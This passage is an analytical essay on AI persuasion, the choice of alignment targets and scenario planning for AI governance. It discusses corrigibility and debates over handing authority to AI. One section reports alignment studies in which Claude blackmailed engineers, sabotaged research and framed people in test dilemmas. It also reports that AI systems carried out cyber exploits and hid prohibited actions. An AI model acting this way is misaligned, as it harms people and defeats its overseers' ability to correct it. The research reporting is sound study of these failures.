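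Open persuasion looks more powerful than covert persuasion, but its overall effect depends on how many people it reaches. If the 21-point effect held outside the experiment and one adult in twenty had such a conversation, average opinion would move by about one point, roughly as much as it would after eight weeks of covert argument with everybody. A campaign that reached half the country could have a far larger effect. But its opponents would probably have a persuasive AI too, and the two might largely cancel out unless one side had much better systems or controlled the platforms people use.

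Neither experiment is good evidence about lasting changes in values. A person's opinion of an economic policy depends on what she wants and on what she thinks the policy will do. If a chatbot convinced someone who puts growth first that a tariff would slow growth, she might turn against the tariff without changing her priorities. Similarly, a person can give to a charity after a good appeal without becoming more generous. The donations do show that AI can change what people do, which may matter more than their values in a scenario about next year's election and less in one about 2050.

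Researchers could test this better by asking people to choose between equity, growth and autonomy on a range of unrelated issues, having them talk to an AI about only one of those issues, and repeating the questions a year or more later. If their answers on the other issues moved in the same direction, the AI probably changed something deeper than an opinion. On present evidence, it is reasonable to write a storyline in which AI persuasion decides a referendum, but there is much less support for one in which chatbots turn a growth-first country into an equity-first one.

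## Whether different social values call for different alignment targets

Developers have to decide how a chatbot should behave in a growth-first country and in an equity-first one, even if chatbots can't turn the first into the second. A company usually trains one assistant and sells it in both. Whether that makes sense depends on the alignment target, because some targets allow different priorities and others set the same priorities for everyone.

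### Kinds of target

The philosopher Iason Gabriel compares several possible alignment targets in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). An AI system could do what its user tells it to, but technical researchers largely agree that they don't want extremely literal obedience. It could instead do what the user meant. That still goes wrong if the user means something foolish or cruel, and a capable system will face situations nobody thought to give instructions about.

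Developers can also infer people's preferences from their choices. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds that developers rely heavily on such preferences in practice, and lists the drawbacks. A person may click on a link without benefiting from it. Preferences can also be "adaptive", meaning that people who have always had little learn to want little. An AI system that gives people what they ask for would then give the poorest people the least, so an equity-first society should be especially wary of adaptive preferences.

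Gabriel prefers values as a target, but according to *Position* (2024), a review of alignment research, someone still has to specify the values and decide who gets to choose them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that most technical work has assumed a single human operator. When many people share a system, they need principles they can agree on, or some of them will impose their views on the rest.

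One answer is to write the principles down. Anthropic does this with a "constitution" for its AI system, Claude, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. In the original version of Anthropic's method, called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and developers then train it on the results. A second answer is to let the public supply the principles.

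Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a third and much more ambitious target in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they would like to be. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the AI would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and pick out the desires that converge. Nobody knows how to build such a system, but the idea is useful as a standard because it separates what people want now from what they would want on reflection.

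### When priorities change

Suppose voters in a growth-first country elect an equity-first government after companies there have already put AI to work.

Systems that follow instructions can adapt at once, but only if the people who instruct them also adapt. The companies that bought most of the computing time would still give most of the instructions, so the new government would have to pass laws about what those companies may ask the systems to do.

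Systems trained on written principles keep the old priorities until someone rewrites the principles and retrains the systems. This can happen quite often. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes substantial revisions since the first version in 2024, prompted by use and public feedback. Outsiders can also see what has changed. But the company decides what to change, and a small country that imports its AI may have little influence.

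Vague principles only hide this problem. *C3AI* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a few general principles about the good of humanity make an assistant fairly harmless, while specific principles help steer its behaviour in detail. Growth-first and equity-first voters could both accept "do what is good for humanity", so nobody would need to change the wording after the election, but the model would still interpret it according to its old training.

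Surveys of public values go out of date, as other polls do. Developers can repeat the survey, but if people have spent the years in between talking to a system aligned to the earlier results, their new answers may partly reflect its influence.

A target built on reflection is supposed to anticipate such changes. If voters turned to equity because they had learned what growth was doing to poor people, a correct extrapolation would already have taken that into account. If they were briefly angry about something else, the AI would carry on as before. This is attractive in theory, but voters would have no way to check the extrapolation, so they couldn't tell whether an AI that overruled an election was acting on what they would want on reflection or had stopped obeying them.

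### One patient and four priorities

Suppose a 68-year-old woman had a heart attack two years ago. Medical guidelines recommend that she keep taking a high dose of a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. Her legs ache, she has given up her volunteer job delivering meals, and she asks an AI system how to stop taking the drug.

The four Dutch definitions of health, as the absence of disease, participation, quality of life by one's own standards or low costs, suggest different answers:

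| What comes first | How the AI system should answer |
|---|---|
| Health | Urge her to stay on treatment. Suggest that she ask her doctor about a different statin or, if none suits her, an expensive injected drug. |
| Participation | Help her look for a dose that lets her deliver meals again, even if her cholesterol stays above the recommended level. |
| Autonomy | Explain how much stopping would raise her risk and ask what matters to her. If she still wants to stop, help her do it as safely as possible. |
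| Cost | Urge her to stay on the cheap tablets, since another heart attack would cost far more. Don't suggest the injections. |

All four systems should also tell her that in trials, people on dummy pills report muscle pain nearly as often as people on statins. Her doctor could stop the drug for a few weeks to see whether the aches go away. If they don't, she has no reason to give up the statin, and the four answers become much the same. The priorities conflict only if the aches do go away. Even then, health and cost are both reasons to choose the tablets, though they conflict over the injections.

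Different answers don't necessarily require different targets. An AI system that asked each patient what mattered most to her, and advised her accordingly, would give different advice to patients with different values. But designing the system this way already puts autonomy first. Someone who puts health first would object that it helps people harm themselves, and someone who puts cost first would point out that other people pay for a patient's next heart attack.

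The choice of target also determines whose wishes count. A system that follows instructions would tell the woman how to stop, unless the hospital running it had told it to stick to the guidelines. A system that worked out what she would want on reflection might consider how she would feel after a second heart attack and advise her to continue, even though she had clearly asked for something else.

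### What happened when companies asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public control of technology, tried to write a constitution from public opinion. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The team used the votes to select rules, then grouped them and rewrote them by hand as principles. It trained one model on this constitution and another on one Anthropic had written.

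The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's model did about as well as Anthropic's on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes this as a sign that alignment could be more democratic, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule.

The experiment is good evidence that members of the public can supply a workable set of principles. It is much weaker evidence of how far their values diverge, because the vote favoured proposals that most people could accept and all the participants lived in one country. *C3AI* pointed out in early 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles in its constitution.

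OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was mostly about where to draw the line on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

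Readers can easily overestimate the agreement that the 80% figure shows. If it counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's list of limitations suggests, random guessing would score 50%. Two people who each agree with the Model Spec on 80% of pairs could also disagree with each other on as many as 40%, if they objected to different pairs. Many people can therefore approve of the document and still disagree a lot with each other.

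OpenAI also asked people to judge each answer without weighing one principle against another. Its example is judging erotica without considering children's safety. But prioritizing something means being willing to give up other good things for it, so a study that leaves out trade-offs can't distinguish a population that puts equity first from one that puts growth first. The Dutch health survey was better in this respect because it forced people to choose.

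OpenAI also made the final decisions. It turned participants' rankings into proposals, partly with an automated process, and did not check the final proposals with the participants. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company adds that public input is less likely to change rules near the top of the Model Spec's hierarchy. That may be sensible for safety, but it gives the public the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

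### One system for people who disagree

Both companies looked mainly for common ground. Researchers in a field called pluralistic alignment try instead to build AI that can serve people who go on disagreeing. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways to do this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), and the woman with aching legs would notice the difference:

- An "Overton" system presents the full range of reasonable answers. She would hear all four, which is fair but leaves her with the same problem she started with.
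- A "steerable" system adopts a particular outlook on request. She could choose participation, or her health service could choose cost for her.
- A "distributional" system gives each answer as often as the population would. If it matched the Dutch survey, 38% of patients in her position would hear the answer that puts participation first, and only 14% the one that puts autonomy first.

The distributional system would be useful for predicting a survey, but its medical advice would depend on chance. Steerable systems are the most promising for scenario writers, because one model could behave differently in societies with different priorities. OpenAI similarly mentions future work on several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different value system.

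Someone would still have to decide who may steer the AI and how far. If individuals steer, an equity-first government can't stop rich people from using AI to get further ahead. If governments steer, a citizen who disagrees with the majority gets an assistant that works against her. Steering doesn't help with decisions a whole country has to make once, such as whether a public health service pays for the injections.

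### Keeping AI open to correction

Societies with different values could perhaps share the modest target of corrigibility, which means an AI lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. This seems to suit every value pathway because a society that changes its mind or realizes it chose badly can then change its AI.

Corrigibility doesn't determine who corrects the AI, since a dictator could correct a corrigible system as easily as a parliament could. It also doesn't determine how often people should overrule the AI, which AI companies have begun to argue about in public.

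Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that if self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that if AI can prevent diseases and disasters better than anyone else, refusing to let it do so may even be unethical. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if the decisions are worse as a result.

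Rival executives Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI objected. Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. According to Mills, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

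The two sides are therefore closer than they appear in the headlines. None of these executives has called for an AI that refuses correction. Castro distinguishes machines governing people from machines doing more of people's work and decision-making on their own, and Amodei rejects only the first.

That distinction is clear for a self-driving car but less clear in a hospital. An AI that recommends a statin is doing a task, while one that decides which patients may have the expensive injections is arguably governing them. A health service could move from the first to the second through a series of small, sensible steps.

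How much decision-making people want to hand to AI depends on their values. Suppose AI makes better medical decisions than any doctor. When humans overrule it, some patients die who would have lived. A society that puts health first therefore has a strong reason to stop overruling it, while one that puts autonomy first would accept some of those deaths. Others object to handing over decisions on religious grounds. Mills cites Maryland governor Wes Moore, who argued from the Book of Genesis that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

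People also disagree about the much longer term. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one contributor contrasts a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a future run by AI would be empty of what we care about, with a "worthy successor" view, which holds that the best futures are radically different from humanity today. Both groups want to avoid an obvious catastrophe, but only the first has a reason to keep humans in charge permanently.

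Corrigibility is therefore a good common target while AI makes mistakes that people can catch, as the modest AI of late 2026 does. Agreement on it will probably weaken as AI improves and human corrections become more likely to make things worse. Scenarios that include only modest AI would miss this disagreement.

### Whether reflection would bring values together

If everyone would agree after enough thought, today's differences in priorities would be temporary, and one alignment target could eventually serve every society. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that full agreement is unlikely.

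There is a serious case that people's values could converge. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy. Many disputes that look moral are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could resolve many of those factual disagreements, point out mistakes in reasoning and find arguments that no human has thought of.

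Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about their value reveals little about what people ultimately want. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer will both support building a hospital. If technology could reshape human lives completely, the first person might aim for a state of undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider close to worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot will be close together after 10 metres whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

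Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If such pressure explains much of today's agreement, people's values might diverge once they no longer need each other's cooperation.

Many people might not act on the results of reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner may suspect that after endless ethical reflection she would spend the money on strangers, but she will probably still buy the present.

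MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that the prospects for moral convergence are poor whatever the nature of morality. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learned them would refuse to follow them. If there are none, people who start with different views and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* uses the example of a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief and a computer scientist who studies abstract patterns on a grid. It is hard to see what shared wish an AI could extrapolate from both.

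These are strong arguments against a single target for the whole future of humanity, but they matter less for the next few decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach a "mostly-great" future, and they think only a narrow range of futures would qualify. Two people who both wanted to maximise pleasure could fall short of that standard because they disagreed about which experiences are best. A country needs far less agreement to decide how a medical AI assistant should treat guidelines.

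According to the World Values Survey, people in industrialising societies have moved from "survival" values towards "self-expression", which might suggest that every pathway leads to something like autonomy-first. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that liberal values may have spread because they suited economies that needed educated workers, and that they would lose this advantage if human labour lost its economic value. A scenario writer who expects very powerful AI therefore shouldn't assume that the trend will continue.

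They put more hope in bargaining. If one person cares about recycling and another about litter, each can adopt the other's habit, and both will think the world has improved. Similarly, a group that puts health first and one that puts autonomy first could run separate clinics with different AI advisers. Bargaining works badly when everyone has to live under the same rule, such as one on who may use AI to design viruses. It also favours people who have something to offer, so supporters of equity might reject it altogether.

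### Whether developers can instil a target at all

A more practical reply is that the choice of target hardly matters until developers can reliably instil one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested that reliability with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time.

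Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But a model trained on cases so close to the test may have learned little else, and this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

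The researchers also tried a different kind of training, using conversations they wrote in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice in line with its constitution. These conversations worked as well as the large set of near-copies while using about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the audits. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

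Most of the advice data's effect came from having Claude reread each draft answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it to fit. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of misbehaviour went back up to 19%. The content of the constitution therefore seems to shape the training a great deal, and a team could use the same method with a constitution written around equity or autonomy. Nobody can infer from these tests how well that would work, though, because people with almost any priorities would condemn blackmail.

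Other recent evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to hide prohibited actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may find it harder to tell which target a model is pursuing.

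Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

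In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection and what a typical human would, he would probably pick Claude. People who want humanity to stay in charge would presumably pick the human, even if they agreed with Hubinger about Claude's character.

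Unreliable training is a good reason to put safety first for very powerful AI, where one failure could ruin every pathway. It is a weaker reason to ignore the choice of target today, because training already influences the ordinary advice AI gives, and an imperfect system can still push millions of patients towards one view of good care.

Progress on failures that everyone condemns may not carry over to questions like these. Chen and colleagues could automate their search because public tests for deception already existed. There is no agreed score for how hard an AI should press a woman to keep taking her statin, and a developer who wanted to suit all four Dutch perspectives would need four separate scores.

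## Whether value-based scenarios change governance decisions

Governments have to regulate, tax and use AI while developers are still learning how to give it the right values. Scenarios can help if reading them would change officials' choices. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) asked American transport experts to judge investments in roads, ports and railways in several futures. They used a helpful standard, counting an investment as robust if it was useful in all or most futures and wasteful in none. Other investments were useful in some futures and wasteful in others.

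The same standard applies to a value axis. Suppose a set of scenarios contains an equity-first future and a growth-first future with the same AI. Officials lose nothing by merging the two unless some policy looks good in one and bad in the other. In that case, they need to know what kind of society will have to live with the policy.

Values can change the verdict on a policy by changing its effects, for example when people ignore a rule they resent. Values can also change how people judge a policy whose effects stay the same.

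### Seventeen obesity policies in four worlds

The British obesity project is the clearest case of a team running this test. Chipperfield and colleagues built four worlds by varying whether society puts the self or the community first and whether it anticipates problems or reacts to them. They then collected 56 ideas for reducing obesity and chose 17 to try out. Experts at a workshop considered whether a government could carry out each policy in each world and how much it would reduce obesity there. Only seven of the 68 ratings were "high", and about a quarter showed no effect or an increase in obesity.

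Eleven policies had a high or medium impact in at least one world:

| Policy | One (self, anticipate) | Two (community, anticipate) | Three (community, react) | Four (self, react) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early help at birth and in infancy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Towns that are easier to walk and cycle in | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Financial pressure on employers to look after staff health | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
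| Help aimed at children and people most at risk | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on the availability of unhealthy food | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A directive effort to make healthy living the norm | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Health as a factor in all planning decisions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Health programmes for the whole population | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A tax on unhealthy food | No | Yes | No | No |
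| Tools for evaluating obesity policies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Devices that monitor diet and exercise | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **6** | **9** | **6** | **2** |

The value axis clearly changes which policies work. Targeted help, limits on unhealthy food, and efforts to change social norms work in both community-first worlds and in neither self-first world. Monitoring devices and evaluation tools do better in Scenario One than in Scenario Two, because private health insurers in Scenario One build them into their services. An official who expected Britain to become more individualistic would therefore choose different policies and expect less from them overall.

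One policy even has opposite effects in the two scenarios. If the government makes streets feel safer, people in Scenario Two deal with the causes of crime and walk more. People in Scenario One instead protect themselves by travelling in private "pods", so they exercise less and obesity rises.

Chipperfield and colleagues conclude that a socially responsible approach "appears to be key" to whether policies work, but their ratings don't clearly support ranking it above foresight. Moving from self-first to community-first adds three effective policies in an anticipating society and four in a reacting one. Moving from reacting to anticipating also adds three or four, depending on whether the society is community-first or self-first.

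Early help was the only policy with a high or medium impact in all four scenarios. The team attributes this to early help working through biology, which will not differ between the scenarios by 2050. Its delivery varies, however. Companies sell it to parents in Scenario One, while in Scenario Four it is one of the few public health services left.

Testing policies against several sets of values does not protect against a mistake about technology. One of the 17 options was to invest in a "magic pill" for obesity. The experts thought it could bring a large benefit in Scenario One but that the search could draw effort away from prevention, and the team listed it among the policies with minimal impact. That judgement looks doubtful now that one in nine American adults takes a weight-loss drug.

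### What governments did with the scenarios

Foresight, the government programme behind the project, reviewed the project's impact a year after publishing the work of Chipperfield and colleagues, mostly by inviting organisations to describe how they had used it. The project's main result was *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*, the government's strategy for England, published in January 2008 with £372 million in funding over three years. According to Foresight, the strategy adopted five policy areas that had looked effective in several of the four worlds. It covered breastfeeding, help for at-risk families, cycling, healthier workplaces, and advertising of unhealthy food to children.

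This use is documented, but it does not prove that the government made better decisions. Obesity was already a priority before the project reported, and some of the initiatives that Foresight lists had separate origins. The project also produced a map of the causes of obesity and a computer model of its future costs, and ministers might have chosen much the same policies using only those.

Susan Jebb, one of the project's scientific advisers, looked back on it after ten years in *Dusting off Foresight's obesity report* (Jebb, 2017). She wrote that the rise in obesity had slowed and that estimates for 2030 were almost ten percentage points lower than the team had feared. She thought it would be "foolish" to credit the report with this, and named the economic model as perhaps its most tangible impact. On this account, the scenarios were meant to help develop a framework for action that would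 survive changes in society, which is a reasonable aim but hard to check.

Organisations were more divided in how they used the Dutch health study. Schoemaker and colleagues report that the health ministry used the trend scenario to set long-term objectives for its National Prevention Programme. ZonMw, which funds Dutch health research, instead made the four challenges (health, participation, autonomy and affordable care) central to its own prevention programme. The team also made a game for national and local policymakers, and several local health services asked about using the method.

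The difference between the ministry and the funder makes sense, because a ministry that wants to set a target for 2030 needs to know where the present trend leads, while a research funder can support studies on all four challenges at once without having to rank them. But ZonMw used the list of challenges, which the team had drawn up before it wrote the four futures. Neither case shows that the four futures for the Netherlands in 2040 changed an official's decision.

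Other kinds of scenarios also have a mixed record. The European Environment Agency warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if the right people don't support them or organisations have no place for them in their routines. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 24 large Australian companies that publish climate scenarios. Many treated the exercise as box-ticking, and only some could point to concrete changes in their investments, business models or handling of risk.

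The same article describes a slower kind of influence at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2006 the centre's leaders rejected three scenarios that took commercial spaceflight seriously, and wrote their own around NASA's traditional destinations. One of the rejected ideas was that the centre should link NASA with commercial and foreign partners. That idea later helped lead to new alliances and a new chief technologist's post. A review after one year would have missed most of this. However, the account comes from a NASA insider, and commercial spaceflight grew so much in those years that the centre might have changed course anyway.

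### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

Case histories can't show what officials would have done without the scenarios, so researchers have begun to run experiments. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues describe a pressing need for evidence that foresight tools work.

Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops at American transport agencies, using real investments and a 30-year planning period. In two of the workshops, experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. They answered before seeing any scenario, after a session on one scenario, and after hearing how the investments fared in the others. Between the first and last questionnaires, 55% of judgements changed at a state transport department and about 70% at a port, although in many cases only the confidence changed. Average confidence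 at the port stayed at 81%.

The direction of the changes is more informative. When the port's experts changed a judgement after working with one scenario, the new judgement was more favourable in 63% of cases for investments that suited the scenario, compared with 47% of cases overall. At the third workshop, in a federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and investing more flexibly. The share of answers favouring specific projects fell from 65% to 50%.

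These workshops had no control group. People who answer the same questions twice within a week will change some answers anyway, and a day's discussion with other experts might have had a similar effect without any scenarios. About 36% of the most confident judgements changed after one scenario, compared with more than 70% of the rest. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since someone who is already certain can't become more certain, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use scenarios to change the minds of confident ministers.

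*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts more directly. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainties as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This is the best evidence here that scenarios can change a choice, though a robust strategy is better only for someone willing to give up some of the gains in good years.

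Studies of business tasks conflict on whether scenarios improve decisions. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, analysing several scenarios helped players of a simulation abandon a strategy that had stopped working. In *Why providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, people who forecast demand for products made worse production decisions when they received scenarios. They seemed to discount the scenario that did not fit the latest sales figures, and they remained overconfident. A government that reads an optimistic and a pessimistic AI scenario just after a striking new model comes out could easily make the same mistake.

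Wording can also affect how wide a range of futures people consider. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 people diagrams of what drives British house prices and deaths from COVID-19, then asked for a high and a low future value. They asked some people for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was £83,000 to £100,000 for plausible values and £174,000 to £213,000 for surprising ones, depending on the diagram.

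Scenario writers usually aim for plausible futures, so they may keep the societies they describe closer to the present than they realise. A team could instead ask for a surprising change in what people want. However, Derbyshire and colleagues measured only how widely people's estimates ranged, and a wider range does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

None of these experiments varied the social values in their scenarios. A suitable trial would give one group of officials scenarios that differ only in AI capability and another group scenarios that also differ in social priorities, then ask both to choose from the same list of policies. If the two groups made the same choices, the extra scenarios would be hard to justify.

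### Three AI policies under three priorities

Without such a trial, a team can at least check on paper whether verdicts would differ. The three invented pathways put equity, growth or individual autonomy first. Suppose each society has AI about as good as the public models of late 2026 and considers three laws:

- **Open release.** Developers must publish the weights of their best models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards.
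- **A slower pace.** Developers must wait two years between one generation of models and the next.
- **Public sharing of AI income.** The government takes half of AI companies' profits and pays everyone the same dividend.

The table gives a likely verdict on each law by each society's own standards.

| Law | Equity-first | Growth-first | Autonomy-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | **For.** Schools and clinics can use the best models without paying the developer | **Against.** Developers have less reason to pay for the next model | **For.** No company can withdraw or change a model that someone relies on |
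| A slower pace | **For.** Workers have time to retrain before AI takes over their jobs | **Against.** New products and higher output arrive later | **Against.** The law stops willing people from building and buying better tools |
| Public sharing | **For.** Everyone gets the same amount | **Against.** Lower profits discourage investment | **Divided.** The dividend gives people more choices, but the tax overrides the choices of those who pay it |

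All three laws pass the test because each looks good under one priority and bad under another. Equity-first and growth-first voters disagree about every law, so a set with only those two pathways would make the laws look like a single package for or against the AI companies. The autonomy-first society is especially useful because its voters would accept open release but reject the slower pace.

Several of these verdicts depend on facts as well as priorities. A growth-first government might support open release if thousands of small firms would earn more from free models than the developers would lose. An equity-first government might oppose delaying the next model if it could act as a doctor for the poorest citizens, who had none. The table is therefore only as reliable as the reasons behind its verdicts, so a team should let people who hold each priority correct those reasons.

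The verdicts also change with the technology. If AI became able to help an ordinary user design a deadly virus, all three societies would have good reason to keep its weights secret, since nobody can recall a published model. Growth-first voters would also have a reason to accept some delay, because a catastrophe would end growth. They could still disagree with equity-first voters about how long the delay should last.

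Public sharing would probably stay in dispute for longer. Very powerful AI makes the dividend much larger, which raises the stakes for its supporters and for the owners who would pay for it. Growth-first voters might support it after losing their jobs, as in the earlier storyline, but by then the owners might have enough power to refuse. For this law, a team needs both axes, because the size of the dividend depends on capability and the decision to pay it depends on what different groups want.

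### Whether real publics disagree

Opinion surveys give some support to the idea that people want different things from AI, but less than the table might suggest. In the United States, far more people think AI is developing too fast than too slowly. If the growth-first view of a slower pace were common there, many more people should say that AI is developing too slowly.

Many Americans may nevertheless put growth first when they have to choose. Survey respondents give nothing up by saying that AI is moving too fast, and they might change their minds if slowing down meant lower wages or later cures for diseases. People can also want a slower pace for different reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs or of losing control of AI, and these reasons would lead them to support different laws.

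People in much of Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America tend to be more nervous. A worldwide agreement to slow AI development would therefore probably face more public resistance in some regions than in others.

But people who share a value can differ in how excited they are about AI. Someone in a town with few doctors and someone in a town with many could care equally about health and still expect very different things from a medical AI. These findings on pace and mood also don't show what people think about open weights or a public dividend. A better survey would make people choose between priorities, as the Dutch health study did, and then ask them about particular laws. If equity-first and growth-first respondents gave similar answers about a law, scenario writers could stop treating it as a dispute about values.

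### Safeguards that suit every pathway

Defenders of capability-led scenarios can reply that governments should start with the policies everyone needs, and that they don't need value branches to find them. With modest AI, at least four safeguards seem to pass under all three priorities:

- Developers test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, before anyone outside can use it.
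- They protect unpublished weights from thieves. Even supporters of open release would rather have developers publish a model after testing it than have criminals steal it first.
- Companies report serious accidents to a regulator, who can warn others.
- Hospitals, power companies and other essential services keep a way to switch off their AI systems and carry on working.

Each of these is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent, and that harm would be bad for people with almost any priorities. Similarly, early help for infants worked in every scenario of the obesity project because the biology was the same.

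Other proposals that sound like safeguards fail. Equity-first voters would support a law requiring a person to approve every decision an AI makes about welfare benefits, to protect claimants who can't afford to appeal. Growth-first voters would object to the cost, and autonomy-first voters would let each claimant choose. A permanent limit on the computing power developers may use for training would divide the three societies much as the two-year wait would.

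The capability-first reply is right that a government unsure of its voters' priorities should start by testing models, since it loses little by testing and a great deal by waiting for a consensus on dividends. But voters who agree on a safeguard can still disagree about its details. Equity-first voters might want developers to publish all their test results, while growth-first voters might want some kept confidential so that competitors can't learn from them.

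Robust safeguards also leave many decisions open. Chipperfield and colleagues found that no policy had a high impact in all four worlds, so they recommended a portfolio, including policies that officials would introduce only as they saw which way society was going. AI policy will need a similar mix. Governments have to set some tax rate for AI companies, even if it is zero, and every rate favours some priorities over others.

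### Who should choose the values

The people who choose the axes decide which of these disputes a government will see. Chipperfield and colleagues relied on experts, and admit that Scenario Two may have scored so well because participants liked a community-minded society that plans ahead. Someone from a free-market think tank might have scored Scenario One's policies higher, or asked why nobody was measuring personal freedom.

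The Dutch team's stakeholder meetings and public survey were a better way to find out which priorities people recognise. But organised groups still contributed first, and people without a union or patient group to represent them could only react to what those groups had produced.

If the people with the power to act choose the axes, they may leave out futures they dislike. The leaders of the Johnson Space Center replaced scenarios they disliked with ones that confirmed their assumptions. AI companies or ministers could similarly leave out a future in which voters want a large share of AI income. But the European Environment Agency warns that decision-makers may ignore scenario work if they have no part in it.

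One way to handle this is to divide the work among different people. Members of the public could name and rank the priorities, a team of writers could turn them into futures, and a separate group could then score the policies. Phadnis and colleagues assigned experts to scenarios at random, with a similar mix of shippers, carriers and officials in each, so nobody could choose to judge the future they liked best. A team building AI scenarios could do the same, and could also record how supporters of each priority score the same policy. Elected politicians would still make the final decision, but they would know where those supporters disagreed.

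The writers would also need a rule for which priorities to keep, since the public will name more than a set of scenarios can include. Popularity is a poor rule. The Dutch perspective that puts personal control first had the least support, so a team that kept only the two most popular perspectives would have dropped it. But in the test of AI laws, autonomy was the priority that separated open release from a slower pace. A team should keep a minority priority if it changes the verdict on an important policy, and can merge a popular priority that changes no verdict with a similar one.

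The hardest people to include are those who live under other governments. A few American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so a law on open release in either country would determine which models schools and hospitals elsewhere can use, even though people there can't vote on it. An international panel could at least tell the scenario writers which priorities are missing, but no one could make the governments concerned act on its advice.
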